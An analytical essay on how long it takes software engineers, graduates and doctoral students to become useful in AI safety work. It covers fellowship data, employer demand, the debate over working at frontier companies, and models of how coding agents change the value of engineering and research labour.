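| Anthropic Fellows, since early 2025 | 4 months | No PhD, papers or machine-learning experience required | Over 65% published work from the fellowship; over 35% joined Anthropic full-time |

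These results are hard to interpret because the programmes select people who would probably have done well anyway. All six ARENA participants with confirmed jobs had secured them before the course began. Of the six in hiring processes, two were there as a direct result of being at ARENA or in the office that hosts it. ARENA reported that four of the 29 participants in its previous course, held in January and February, were in hiring processes and 24 were applying for jobs or planning to. It collected these figures at the end of each course, so they don't show how many people found work later or how long it took.

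The 80% figure is MATS's own count, and it covers people who have had at least a year to find a job. MATS's 2025 alumni survey is a weak check on that figure because the 123 people who chose to respond were mostly engaged or successful alumni, and the survey's table gives a higher share in safety jobs than its written summary does. The survey is more informative about how long research takes to appear. Among respondents from the two most recent groups, 12 out of 33 had published something since joining MATS, compared with 22 out of 30 from the two groups before them, who had had more time. A new fellow's first paper will probably take anywhere from a few months to a year.

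The wait to get in can be longer than the training. In 2026, ARENA opened applications for its summer course on 24 February, tested and interviewed candidates in March and April, and started teaching on 25 May. MATS closed applications for its ten-week autumn programme on 7 June and began the programme 16 weeks later, on 28 September. Someone who did both would have had 15 weeks of training in just over nine months, from applying to ARENA in late February to finishing MATS on 4 December.

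MATS now runs three programmes a year, so a rejected applicant waits about four months for the next one. Returning applicants do better than first-timers, but this may be partly because stronger candidates are more likely to reapply.

Some preparation helps people get a place without making them better at the work. MATS (2026) compared several years of applications with mentors' later ratings and found, in three separate intakes, that a standard coding test predicted who would be admitted but not how well they would do. Coding ability may still matter for the work, since mentors rated only people who were admitted, most of whom had presumably done well on the test. But practising coding puzzles for two months mainly shortens a newcomer's search for a place, and they may still have most of the job to learn.

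### Engineering from three starting points

Experienced software engineers have the shortest path. Their main gap is usually machine learning, and they can gauge it with Jones's test of fixing a serious bug in a major machine-learning library. ARENA covers the basics in five weeks, and its participants guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken about ten. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time course for people who can't leave their jobs.

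Engineers can also teach themselves by rebuilding published research. *Ryan Carey on how to transition*, an older guide for software engineers, includes advice from Daniel Ziegler, who had moved from software engineering to OpenAI. He recommended fully replicating one paper, then roughly reimplementing several others without trying to match their performance. Replications strengthen an application and give the engineer practice at the kind of work a research team would want done. One to three months seems a reasonable guess for how long a good engineer would need.

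A new graduate has a harder time, because many employers want experience as well as skill. Google DeepMind, for example, asks for three years. A graduate could spend those years in an ordinary software job, or try to get in sooner through a fellowship. Anthropic's January 2027 intake includes a track for machine-learning systems and performance, and the main technical requirement for the programme is strong Python, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from an American engineering school. A fellowship could save a graduate two years or more, but getting a place is uncertain.

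Lieberum fell between these two cases. He already knew far more machine learning than most software engineers, so he mainly needed programming practice. A few months of it might have been enough for a research team that didn't require years of prior employment.

Jobs in production safeguards take the longest to reach, because Anthropic asks for four to ten or more years of software experience. A new graduate who wants one may therefore wait as long as a doctoral student, or considerably longer, and will probably spend most of that time on software unrelated to safety, whereas a doctoral student with the right supervisor can work on safety throughout. A senior engineer at a bank or a cloud company may already have nearly everything the job requires.

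### Can someone switch in three months?

80,000 Hours now encourages people to move quickly. In May 2026 its cofounder, Benjamin Todd, said on its podcast that people without any background in AI could get into some roles in operations, communications and policy in a couple of months. He didn't say anything as optimistic about research or engineering.

The plan he outlined would suit technical people too. It begins with 11 essential readings and an introductory course. The newcomer then picks a type of role and asks people at organisations they want to join what to do over the next three months to become the best candidate. After that, they apply widely and build a project employers can look at.

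Todd also recommended a three-month guide by one of the charity's career advisers, who has spoken to hundreds of people about working on AI risk. The adviser thinks that people from many backgrounds can make the switch in three months if they are efficient and driven, and reports that almost everyone who succeeded had followed the guide's steps. We can't tell from this how many people followed the same steps and failed, or how long the successful ones took. The adviser also accepts that someone with little relevant experience might first need a year building skills in another job, such as software engineering.

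Three months looks ambitious even for a strong programmer, since ARENA's courses start that long after applications open. An experienced engineer could plausibly become a good applicant in three months, and a lucky one might have an offer. Most people will probably need longer to start doing useful work.

There is still a good reason to apply early. ARENA says techniques in the field can become obsolete within months, so someone who studies alone for a year before applying anywhere may find part of what they learned out of date.

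### Learning with AI tools

AI tools could shorten the learning stage by explaining papers, finding bugs and giving feedback at any hour. But a beginner who lets an agent write all the code might never learn to recognise when the code is wrong.

ARENA's surveys give a rough check on how much time AI tools save. At the end of each course, participants guess how long they would have needed to learn the material alone, which in 2026 could include using AI. The average guess was 9.4 weeks in February and 9.6 in June. For interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, the average fell from 3.5 weeks to 3.2 and then 2.4 over three successive courses, but it rose for the basics of neural networks, from 1.6 weeks in February to 2.6 in June.

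If AI were quickly making it easier to learn alone, the total should have fallen. But these are only guesses, and the June group had fewer experienced software engineers and a larger curriculum, which could have hidden a modest improvement.

One participant said that ARENA mainly helped by providing the structure and motivation they needed to learn the material at all, rather than by speeding up their learning. An AI tutor that can answer any question may not help someone like that much, because they already had access to the material and weren't getting through it.

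We can't tell from the surveys whether AI weakens learning, because ARENA didn't compare people who relied on agents with people who didn't. But its teaching suggests what a beginner might lose by relying on agents. Participants spend a day building GPT-2 from scratch, although an agent could now do it for them, and one said the day felt like learning months of work in a few hours. Writing the code yourself teaches you where it tends to fail, so an engineer who has never done it might well miss an agent's mistakes.

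AI also gives newcomers more to learn. When ARENA asked participants what else the course should cover, working with coding agents was among the most common requests. Using AI can also hurt an application. MATS found signs that its selection process had penalised applications with more AI-written text, even though it had no explicit policy on such text.

On this evidence, it would be unwise to plan on AI shortening the learning stage by much. AI can help someone finish a portfolio project sooner, but employers will want to know whether the applicant understands what they built.

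### Lead times by role and starting point

There are good figures for how long a PhD takes, but not for how long safety employers take to hire someone or how long new staff take to become productive. Three to six months for hiring and one to three months for becoming productive seem reasonable guesses, so the table adds four to nine months to the learning time for each job. For fellowships, it instead uses the programmes' own dates, which are about three to four and a half months apart from application deadline to start, and adds four to twelve months for a first paper.

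| Role | Starting point | Learning or required experience | Total lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | Experienced software engineer | 0–3 months (guess) | 4–12 months (guess) |
| Research engineer | New graduate | 1–3 years (guess, based partly on job adverts) | 1.3–3.8 years (guess) |
| Production safeguards engineer | Senior software engineer | None, if they meet the advert's requirements | 4–9 months (guess) |
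| Production safeguards engineer | New graduate | 4–10 years (employer's requirement) | 4.3–10.8 years (part guess) |
| Research fellow | Strong programmer who wins a place | 0–3 months (guess) | 7–20 months (waiting time measured, the rest guessed) |
| Research scientist with a PhD | Graduate starting a doctorate | 5–5.7 years (measured in Germany, the Netherlands and the US) | 5.3–6.5 years (part guess), with some useful work possible from the second year (guess) |

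## What one more researcher or engineer is worth today

An experienced software engineer may be doing useful safety work within a year, while someone who starts a doctorate needs five or six. That head start only matters if the engineer adds something the field would otherwise lack, which depends heavily on supervision in a fast-growing field. An organisation can rent computers and advertise jobs within weeks, but people take years to learn which safety experiments are worth running, and newcomers need time with people who already know.

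Suppose a senior researcher does 200 units of work a year. A new graduate joins her team and does 60 units in the first year, but takes up a fifth of her time, which reduces her own work by 40. The team gains 20 units. An engineer with six years' experience also does 60 units but takes up only a twentieth of her time, which reduces her work by 10, so the team gains 50 units, two and a half times as much as it gains from the graduate.

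If the senior researcher already supervises as many people as she can, another graduate can join only by taking someone else's place, which greatly reduces the graduate's marginal value. Someone who needs almost no supervision avoids this problem, and someone who can supervise others creates new places. Yams and colleagues estimated that one good manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, people who run experiments quickly and learn from each result. They judged such a manager to be worth 2.5 to 5 employees, if the organisation could find the extra staff and couldn't have hired them without the manager.

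### What employers wanted in 2024

That estimate comes from the first of two interview studies by MATS. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff held 31 interviews, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others. They wanted to test the common claim that AI safety was mainly short of research leaders, and found it only partly true. They promised anonymity and published the general consensus without saying how many interviewees held each view.

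Most employers wanted Iterators. Few wanted new Connectors, the people who create new research directions.

| Employer or funder | First priority | Second priority | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier companies, which build the most advanced models | Iterators | Amplifiers | A large backlog of experiments |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers | The founder already supplies the ideas |
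| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | Too few people to manage staff and projects |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors | A preference for work on existing research directions |

Most small organisations had grown up around one Connector's idea and didn't need another Connector. When MATS asked one interviewee about hiring another "big ideas" person, the interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because many such people had ideas that weren't. Most organisations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record. But many inexperienced would-be Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes, apparently more than employers needed.

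AI safety was probably still short of engineers in 2024, as Jones had claimed in 2021, at least of engineers who could also run experiments, although engineers appear only once in the table, in second place. Nearly every job at a frontier company required excellent programming, because many developers would be overwhelmed by code on that scale. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team also objected that the study undervalued research engineers, saying that one of the team's best-known papers would have been impossible without them. Yams and colleagues replied that they saw research engineering as largely an Iterator's job.

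Another reader pointed out that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. A good Connector may start a new organisation that employs ten Iterators, but no employer would have listed that as a vacancy. Yams and colleagues deliberately said little about founders. Their results are a good guide to who could get a job in 2024, but a weaker guide to who would have done the most good.

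A third reader worried that if 100 people already work on interpretability, they have presumably done most of the easy experiments, so the next Iterator will add less. Yams and colleagues thought the field was far from that point. Many interviewees had asked for around 50 extra Iterators, with ten or so Amplifiers to manage them, but only one or two Connectors. Yams and colleagues thought each research direction probably had enough work for more than 100 Iterators, but was limited by a shortage of managers and, to a lesser extent, money.

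### What employers wanted in late 2025

MATS studied the subject again in the last quarter of 2025, through 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman conducted all of them and wrote up his overall impressions, not measurements. Some differences from 2024 may therefore come from the change of interviewer or the choice of interviewees.

This time the main shortage was of senior people. MATS found many talented juniors trying to enter the field and too few people able to supervise them. Even when there is money for more juniors, each senior researcher can mentor only so many before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations have responded by becoming extremely selective. They look for people who can set their own direction and contribute almost immediately, and they trust a colleague's experience of working with a candidate more than interviews, degrees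 or even publications. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, gave a similar account at about the same time. He told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that mentorship was still the field's main bottleneck. Research group leaders had told him they had more ideas than they could carry out and needed staff to work on them. Haimes asked whether the field was training paralegals when it needed lawyers. Kidd said this was a misunderstanding of Iterators, who work within an existing line of research but form their own hypotheses and need strong research taste, unlike engineers carrying out a task list. Haimes replied that he had met one or two MATS alumni with excellent technical skills who weren't rigorous enough at forming and testing hypotheses.

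Kidd's figures are somewhat surprising given the shortage of mentors. He said that 275 people had applied to mentor at the next summer programme, and that at least 100 of those rejected were good enough for him to recommend to other programmes. The likely explanation is that mentoring a fellow for three months is much easier than employing someone for years. Many of these applicants probably have time to mentor but no budget or authority to hire. If so, a newcomer may find it much easier to get a fellowship than a job afterwards.

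Frontier companies fill most production jobs with their own engineers, so a senior engineer from another industry may meet every requirement in the advert and still add little, because the company could have moved someone from another team instead. But that transfer would take an engineer away from other work, which at these companies often means making AI more capable.

Both studies come from an organisation that trains people for these jobs, so it has a reason to find that employers value programmes like its own. Its finding that employers can't take on many juniors is more believable, because it had no obvious reason to report that.

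### What employers expected next

The employers interviewed in late 2025 still mainly wanted Iterators, but they didn't expect that to last. Most of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. Organisations also expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years (late 2027 to late 2030).

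A new graduate who starts preparing now for a research engineering job may need 1.3 to 3.8 years to become useful, and so would be ready between early 2028 and late 2030, just as demand for junior engineers is supposed to be falling. An experienced engineer could be ready in 2027. A doctoral student would finish after the whole period, and would need to be able to set a research direction by then, because employers expect to have less use for researchers who can only carry out experiments.

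It is unclear how reliable these forecasts are. In 2024, interviewees disagreed about future needs. When a reader asked in the comments how well the first study had held up, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally checked. His impression was that the three types of worker were still a good description, though the emphasis had shifted. The reader worried that jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers might never appear. Employers can sincerely say they will need people with new ideas and still not advertise a job for one, particularly if the founder already has plenty of ideas.

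### Some 600 staff and 2,000 fellows

AI safety is a small field. In September 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on the technical side, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 or so worked in policy, advocacy and other non-technical roles. The number of technical staff had been growing by roughly 21% a year. This was faster than the trend up to 2022, which would have led to only 484 technical staff by 2025.

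These figures are probably too low. They come from a list of known safety organisations and estimates of each one's staff, and they leave out many academics, several Chinese groups and people whose safety work is labelled as something else. An insider estimated that one research centre with a listed staff of ten had about 18 technical people. But the true number is unlikely to be in the tens of thousands. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

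If technical staff numbers kept growing by 21%, the field added about 125 jobs in the following year. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programmes in 2026. That makes at least 16 graduates for each new job.

The real ratio must be lower, because some people complete more than one fellowship, and staff who leave also create openings. But even if the field were three times as large as the count and growing by 50% a year, it would have added only 900 jobs, fewer than half the number of fellows. MATS's alumni from before 2025 have done much better than this ratio suggests, but they came from one of the most selective programmes, and most of them looked for work when they had fewer graduates to compete with.

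Growth also affects the choice between joining the field now and doing a PhD first. The field had roughly 725 technical staff in autumn 2026. At 21% growth a year, it would have about 2,300 by autumn 2032, when a student who starts a five-year doctorate next year would finish. If each doubling of the field adds the same amount of progress, one more person adds progress in inverse proportion to the field's size. An average entrant in 2032 would then add about a third as much as one now.

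This is a drawback of a doctorate, but only for an average entrant. If supervisors are still scarce in 2032, a researcher who can direct a team of juniors may contribute more then than they would as a junior today. The engineer will also have five years' experience by then and may be supervising people too.

### Who would get the job otherwise

Even when many people apply for a post, employers sometimes leave it empty because they can't find someone good enough. A successful applicant adds much more if the post would otherwise have stayed empty. In the earlier example, the best applicant would do 100 units of work a year but add only 10, because the team would otherwise hire the runner-up. If there is instead a 30% chance that the team would leave the post empty all year, the best applicant adds 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37 units on average.

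Safety organisations do leave posts empty, even when many people apply. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with heads of organisations and recruitment staff. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post, and one recruiter regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who looked good enough to advance immediately. Yet posts stayed open for months, and some organisations said they would rather leave a post empty than make a bad hire. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

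Some of this caution seems reasonable. One organisation gave trial work to people with impressive operations CVs, and they did surprisingly badly, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. So even among 670 applicants, very few may be able to do the job. But most of these interviews concerned operations, policy and communications. Engineering skill is easier to test, so a team hiring an engineer has less reason to fear a bad choice and may be more willing to take the runner-up.

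There is almost no direct evidence on replaceability. None of the training programmes covered in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* had published anything on whether employers would have hired someone else. 80,000 Hours came closest, with 15 cases in which its headhunters placed a candidate whom the hiring organisation hadn't otherwise been considering. Even then, the organisation might have found another good candidate a month later.

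Kidd told Haimes that a few people probably account for most of the impact of research, as in academia generally. If he is right, the best researchers are very hard to replace and most others are fairly easy to replace. Someone choosing between research and engineering at 22 can't know which group they would be in. The average value of a researcher would be a poor guide to their own prospects, because a few exceptional people would pull it up.

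For most newcomers, the advantage comes from needing little supervision. An experienced engineer who understands experiments already has part of that advantage, but a new graduate in either role mostly doesn't, and competes with many other applicants. A good PhD may teach a student to work independently, and employers say they lack people who can, but it takes more than five years.

### The dispute over frontier companies

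All of this assumes that a safety hire makes AI safer. People dispute this for frontier companies, because those companies also build the technology that safety staff worry about.

The argument became much more prominent in September 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the risk that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that important staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public attention, which grew further when the heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown.

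On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argued that safety work inside these companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with a company's main aim of preparing its next model for release. In his view, the companies' leaders talk about the danger but have given safety research a lower priority and kept working towards AI that improves itself. He rejected the usual defence that a more careful company or country must build such AI first, because he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely.

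Bengio admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm, and he suspects that others now reason the same way. He is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to try to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that it lacked time and people, just after the governments of Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work. His interest in recruiting is a reason to treat his view with some caution, as it was for Jones when he was hiring engineers for Anthropic.

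Bengio accepted that there are real reasons to stay. Staff at frontier companies have far more information and resources than outsiders, and some safety work is only possible there. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can put a safeguard into Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving a major funder of AI safety to help design Claude's character and the principles behind it. Someone who thinks such choices matter a great deal can make them in few other places.

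Staff also worry about who would replace them. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they and their companies stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton chose to join METR, which assesses AI companies' systems from outside. He thought the public would never support slowing AI development while it couldn't see what was happening inside the companies, and he wanted to show that independent checks were possible.

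The argument that someone else would take the job anyway is weaker than it looks, because it applies to the good a person does as well as the harm. Suppose an engineer's safety work does 10 units of good a year, but the job also speeds up AI development enough to do 4 units of harm. If an equally careful engineer would otherwise take the job, accepting it adds almost no good or harm. To defend taking it, the engineer has to claim to be better than the replacement, either at the work or at objecting when something is wrong. If the company would otherwise have left the post empty, the engineer is responsible for all 10 units of good and all 4 of harm.

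Objecting from inside a company is at least possible. Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic, has said publicly that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. But Bengio quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen anyway and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. Both accounts may well be true, but the second is probably more typical of what a newcomer who plans to influence a company from inside will find, since a junior employee has much less say than Hubinger.

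### Whether the objection weighs more on engineers

Bengio addressed his letter to researchers, but the objection is probably stronger for engineers. A system that splits a large model across eight chips so that a safety team can question it may be just as useful to the team training its successor. Yams and colleagues noted that nearly everything a frontier company does relies on code written in-house, so good code stays useful for years. Engineers are also easy to move, so a company that transfers one into safeguards can transfer them back when a big training run falls behind schedule.

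Researchers can also speed up AI, sometimes by much more than engineers do, because every competitor can use a published idea, while an engineer's code mostly stays within one company. For example, safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and their choices are used to train it to give the kind they prefer. This method made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell, and people in AI safety still argue about whether it did more good than harm.

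The two sides disagree about how much harm an hour spent speeding up AI does compared with the good an hour spent on safety does. Suppose a quarter of an engineer's effort ends up speeding up AI development and the rest goes into safety. The job then does net harm only if the harm per hour is more than three times the good. For a researcher who diverts a tenth of their effort, the threshold is nine times. These shares are made up, and the share for a researcher who invents the next popular training method could easily exceed the engineer's. Someone who agrees with Bengio that the race itself is the main danger may think the true ratio is higher than nine.

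The task therefore matters more than the job title. An engineer who builds tests for deception or a monitoring system that catches misuse adds little to the next model's abilities, but one who makes all of the company's experiments run twice as fast adds a lot, even if they work on the safety team. Applicants can ask in an interview which other teams use the code they would write, and whether the company has recently moved safety engineers onto other work.

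People who find Bengio's argument convincing can still choose either career. Of the roughly 620 technical safety staff counted in 2025, only about 90 worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The count probably understates the companies' share, but it includes about 50 people at the AI Security Institute, 31 at METR and others at dozens of smaller groups. Engineers at these organizations give up direct access to the newest models' code, and so the chance to build safeguards into those models, but they can still build the tests that outsiders use to check the companies' claims.

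## How each role's value changes as AI does more of the research

Lieberum's second question was how much one more engineer or researcher would add in the years just before human-level AI. The shortages of late 2025 are a poor guide because AI will do much more of the work by then. AI could make engineers less valuable by writing the code, or more valuable by letting each of them build far more. A small model shows what determines which effect is larger.

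### A model with two kinds of work

Suppose a safety team's output, Y, depends on two inputs. C is the amount of code the team has to work with. N is everything else that research needs, such as choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results. A standard formula from economics combines them as

Y = √(C × N).

Both inputs start at 1, so output is 1. Doubling both inputs doubles a team's output, but doubling only its code raises output by 41%, because the team still has the same number of good questions to use the code on. The value of an hour of any kind of work is the extra output from spending a little more time on it. At the start, an hour of coding is worth as much as an hour of anything else.

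If AI makes each coding hour 8 times as productive, C rises to 8, N stays at 1, and output rises to √8, or 2.83. Because code is now more plentiful, each extra unit adds only 0.354 times as much output as before. But a coding hour produces eight units, so it becomes 8 × 0.354 = 2.83 times as valuable. With more code to support each idea, an hour of the other work also becomes 2.83 times as valuable, so engineers and researchers gain equally.

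Suppose instead that AI writes code on its own, supplying 7 units while the human coders still supply 1. C is again 8 and output is again 2.83, but an hour of human coding still produces one unit, so the value of that hour falls to 0.35 of what it was. The value of a researcher's hour still rises 2.83-fold. An outsider who saw only the team's code and results couldn't tell the two cases apart, although an engineer is worth eight times as much in the first.

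The square-root formula may be too generous to code. If code and the rest of research are strong complements, so that neither is much use without the other, a better formula is

Y = 2CN/(C + N).

With N fixed at 1, output can never reach 2, however much code the team has. If AI makes coding hours 8 times as productive, then under this formula a coding hour is worth only about 40% as much as before, while an hour of the other work is worth about 3.2 times as much.

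| What AI does | Formula | Team output | Value of a coding hour | Value of a non-coding hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes coding hours 8 times as productive | √(CN) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Supplies 7 units of code unaided | √(CN) | 2.83 | 0.35 | 2.83 |
| Makes coding hours 8 times as productive | 2CN/(C + N) | 1.78 | 0.40 | 3.16 |
| Supplies 7 units of code unaided | 2CN/(C + N) | 1.78 | 0.05 | 3.16 |

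These figures assume that everyone keeps doing the same work, but a sensible team would change how it divides its time. In the third row, the team does best if its members cut their coding from half of their time to about a quarter, which raises output from 1.78 to 2.18. An hour of either kind of work is then worth 2.18 times what it was at the start. In the second row, the team should stop coding altogether, which would raise its output from 2.83 to 3.74. Engineers therefore share in the gains if they can do the other work, but may not if they can only code.

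### Whether agents replace engineers or speed them up

With C at 8, an engineer's hour is worth as much as before if it yields 2.83 units of code that the AI wouldn't have produced alone. That hour yields 8 units in the first row of the table and 1 in the second. The AI companies' own data suggest that agents in 2026 fall between these cases and are moving towards the second.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. Running time is a crude measure, since an agent that makes no progress all day counts as much as one that finds a serious bug. The agents also still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

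OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of this improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give to an agent.

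From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Both tasks are engineering, which suggests that AI may take over some parts of engineering years before others. People who predict that AI will automate engineering before research tend to overlook this difference. Serving code is also closer than monitoring to the work in production safeguards jobs for which employers ask for four to ten years of experience, so the engineering jobs that take people longest to qualify for may also be the last that AI takes over.

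Demand for troubleshooting help, by contrast, appears to have fallen. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions to work on other system improvements. The engineers apparently had no trouble finding other work to do.

High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. That fits the idea that people still choose the direction of the research, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI measured the share in tokens, the pieces of text a model produces. Deciding to abandon a project might take one sentence, while its code might take thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did a lot of it.

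Anthropic has gone at least as far. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers mostly direct Claude and review its work. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little background, and in about two hours it found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two or three days. By August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's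 own ratings.

Under this arrangement the engineer does less and less coding but still matters, because someone has to notice the crash, decide that it is worth an agent's time and approve the fix.

### From eight times the code to 2.5 times the research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, tried to estimate how much more research the extra code represents.

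Kwa starts with a version of the square-root formula that lets the importance of coding vary. If researchers spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, and their code output has risen by a factor M, then their research output has risen by M^β. People Kwa asked typically put β at about half. With M at 8, that gives 8^0.5, or a 2.83-fold gain. The answer depends heavily on this guess, since the gain would be 1.87-fold with β at 30% and 4.29-fold with β at 70%.

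In case the square-root formula is wrong, Kwa also tried a more general one with a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code and other research work can substitute for each other. Setting σ = 1 gives the square-root formula, and σ = 0.5 gives the strong-complements formula. He also assumed researchers could move their time to whichever work was more valuable. For each σ, he calculated how much AI must have sped up each hour of coding to produce the observed eightfold rise in code.

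| σ | Speed-up per coding hour | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column barely changes. If code and the rest of research are strong complements, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it, so they produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding enormously faster, which frees most of their time for other work. If the two are close substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to produce that much code. The result is also partly a coincidence, because the effect of σ roughly cancels out when code output has risen by a factor of e², about 7.4, which is close to 8.

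Kwa also uses the table to argue against very strong complements. He doubts that AI has made coding more than 23 times faster or that Anthropic's staff spend less than 17% of their time on it, so σ is probably at least 0.5. The third row of the earlier table, where a coding hour falls to 0.4 of its old value, is therefore at the edge of what he finds plausible. But this argument only works if people spend their time where it helps research most. If they write extra code because agents have made it easy and fun, the true σ could be lower, and engineers' extra code could be worth less.

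Kwa considers several reasons his estimate may be too high. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which would lower the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI-written code may also be wordier. In an early-2025 METR experiment, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with a central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise in code to about 4.4-fold and the gain in research output to roughly 2. Some of the code is also barely useful. Kwa's colleagues have built things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks.

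His central estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, not counting any help with work other than coding. If AI also made the non-coding work 1.3 times as fast, a productivity multiplier of 2.83 would become 3.22. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

People's own estimates are similar. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and made them three times as fast. The model predicts this gap between speed and value if AI mostly helps with work that has become plentiful. Such estimates may be unreliable, though. Kwa recalls that developers in METR's experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

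When OpenAI surveyed its staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. If output were proportional to headcount, this would mean that agents increased each person's output by about two-thirds, since 60% of the team with agents would do as much as the whole team without them. But respondents presumably imagined losing their least useful colleagues first, possibly including newcomers, in which case the implied gain is smaller.

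### What the METR assessment adds

When each person produces more research, AI development speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing to the power 0.45. Under that formula, multiplying research labour by 2.83 multiplies the speed of progress by only 1.77.

METR measured progress more directly in the report that moved so many forecasts in November. Its staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures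 from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4.

Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

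How the speed-up happens matters more for a career choice than its exact size. According to Globaia, a website that summarised the findings, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff had seen "signs of life". This is closer to the first row of the earlier table than to the second, so an engineer who works well with agents is probably worth more in late 2026 than an engineer was in 2024.

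None of these studies measured what an additional engineer would add. Kwa's 2.5 is an average, and a team can be 2.5 times as productive whether AI has made its engineers far more useful or nearly unnecessary. To measure an additional engineer's contribution, a company would have to compare teams that gained an engineer with teams that didn't, and no company seems to have published such a comparison.

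### How far behind judgement is

AI is already better than people at some experimental work with a fixed goal. When Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make a small AI training program run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The best model averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

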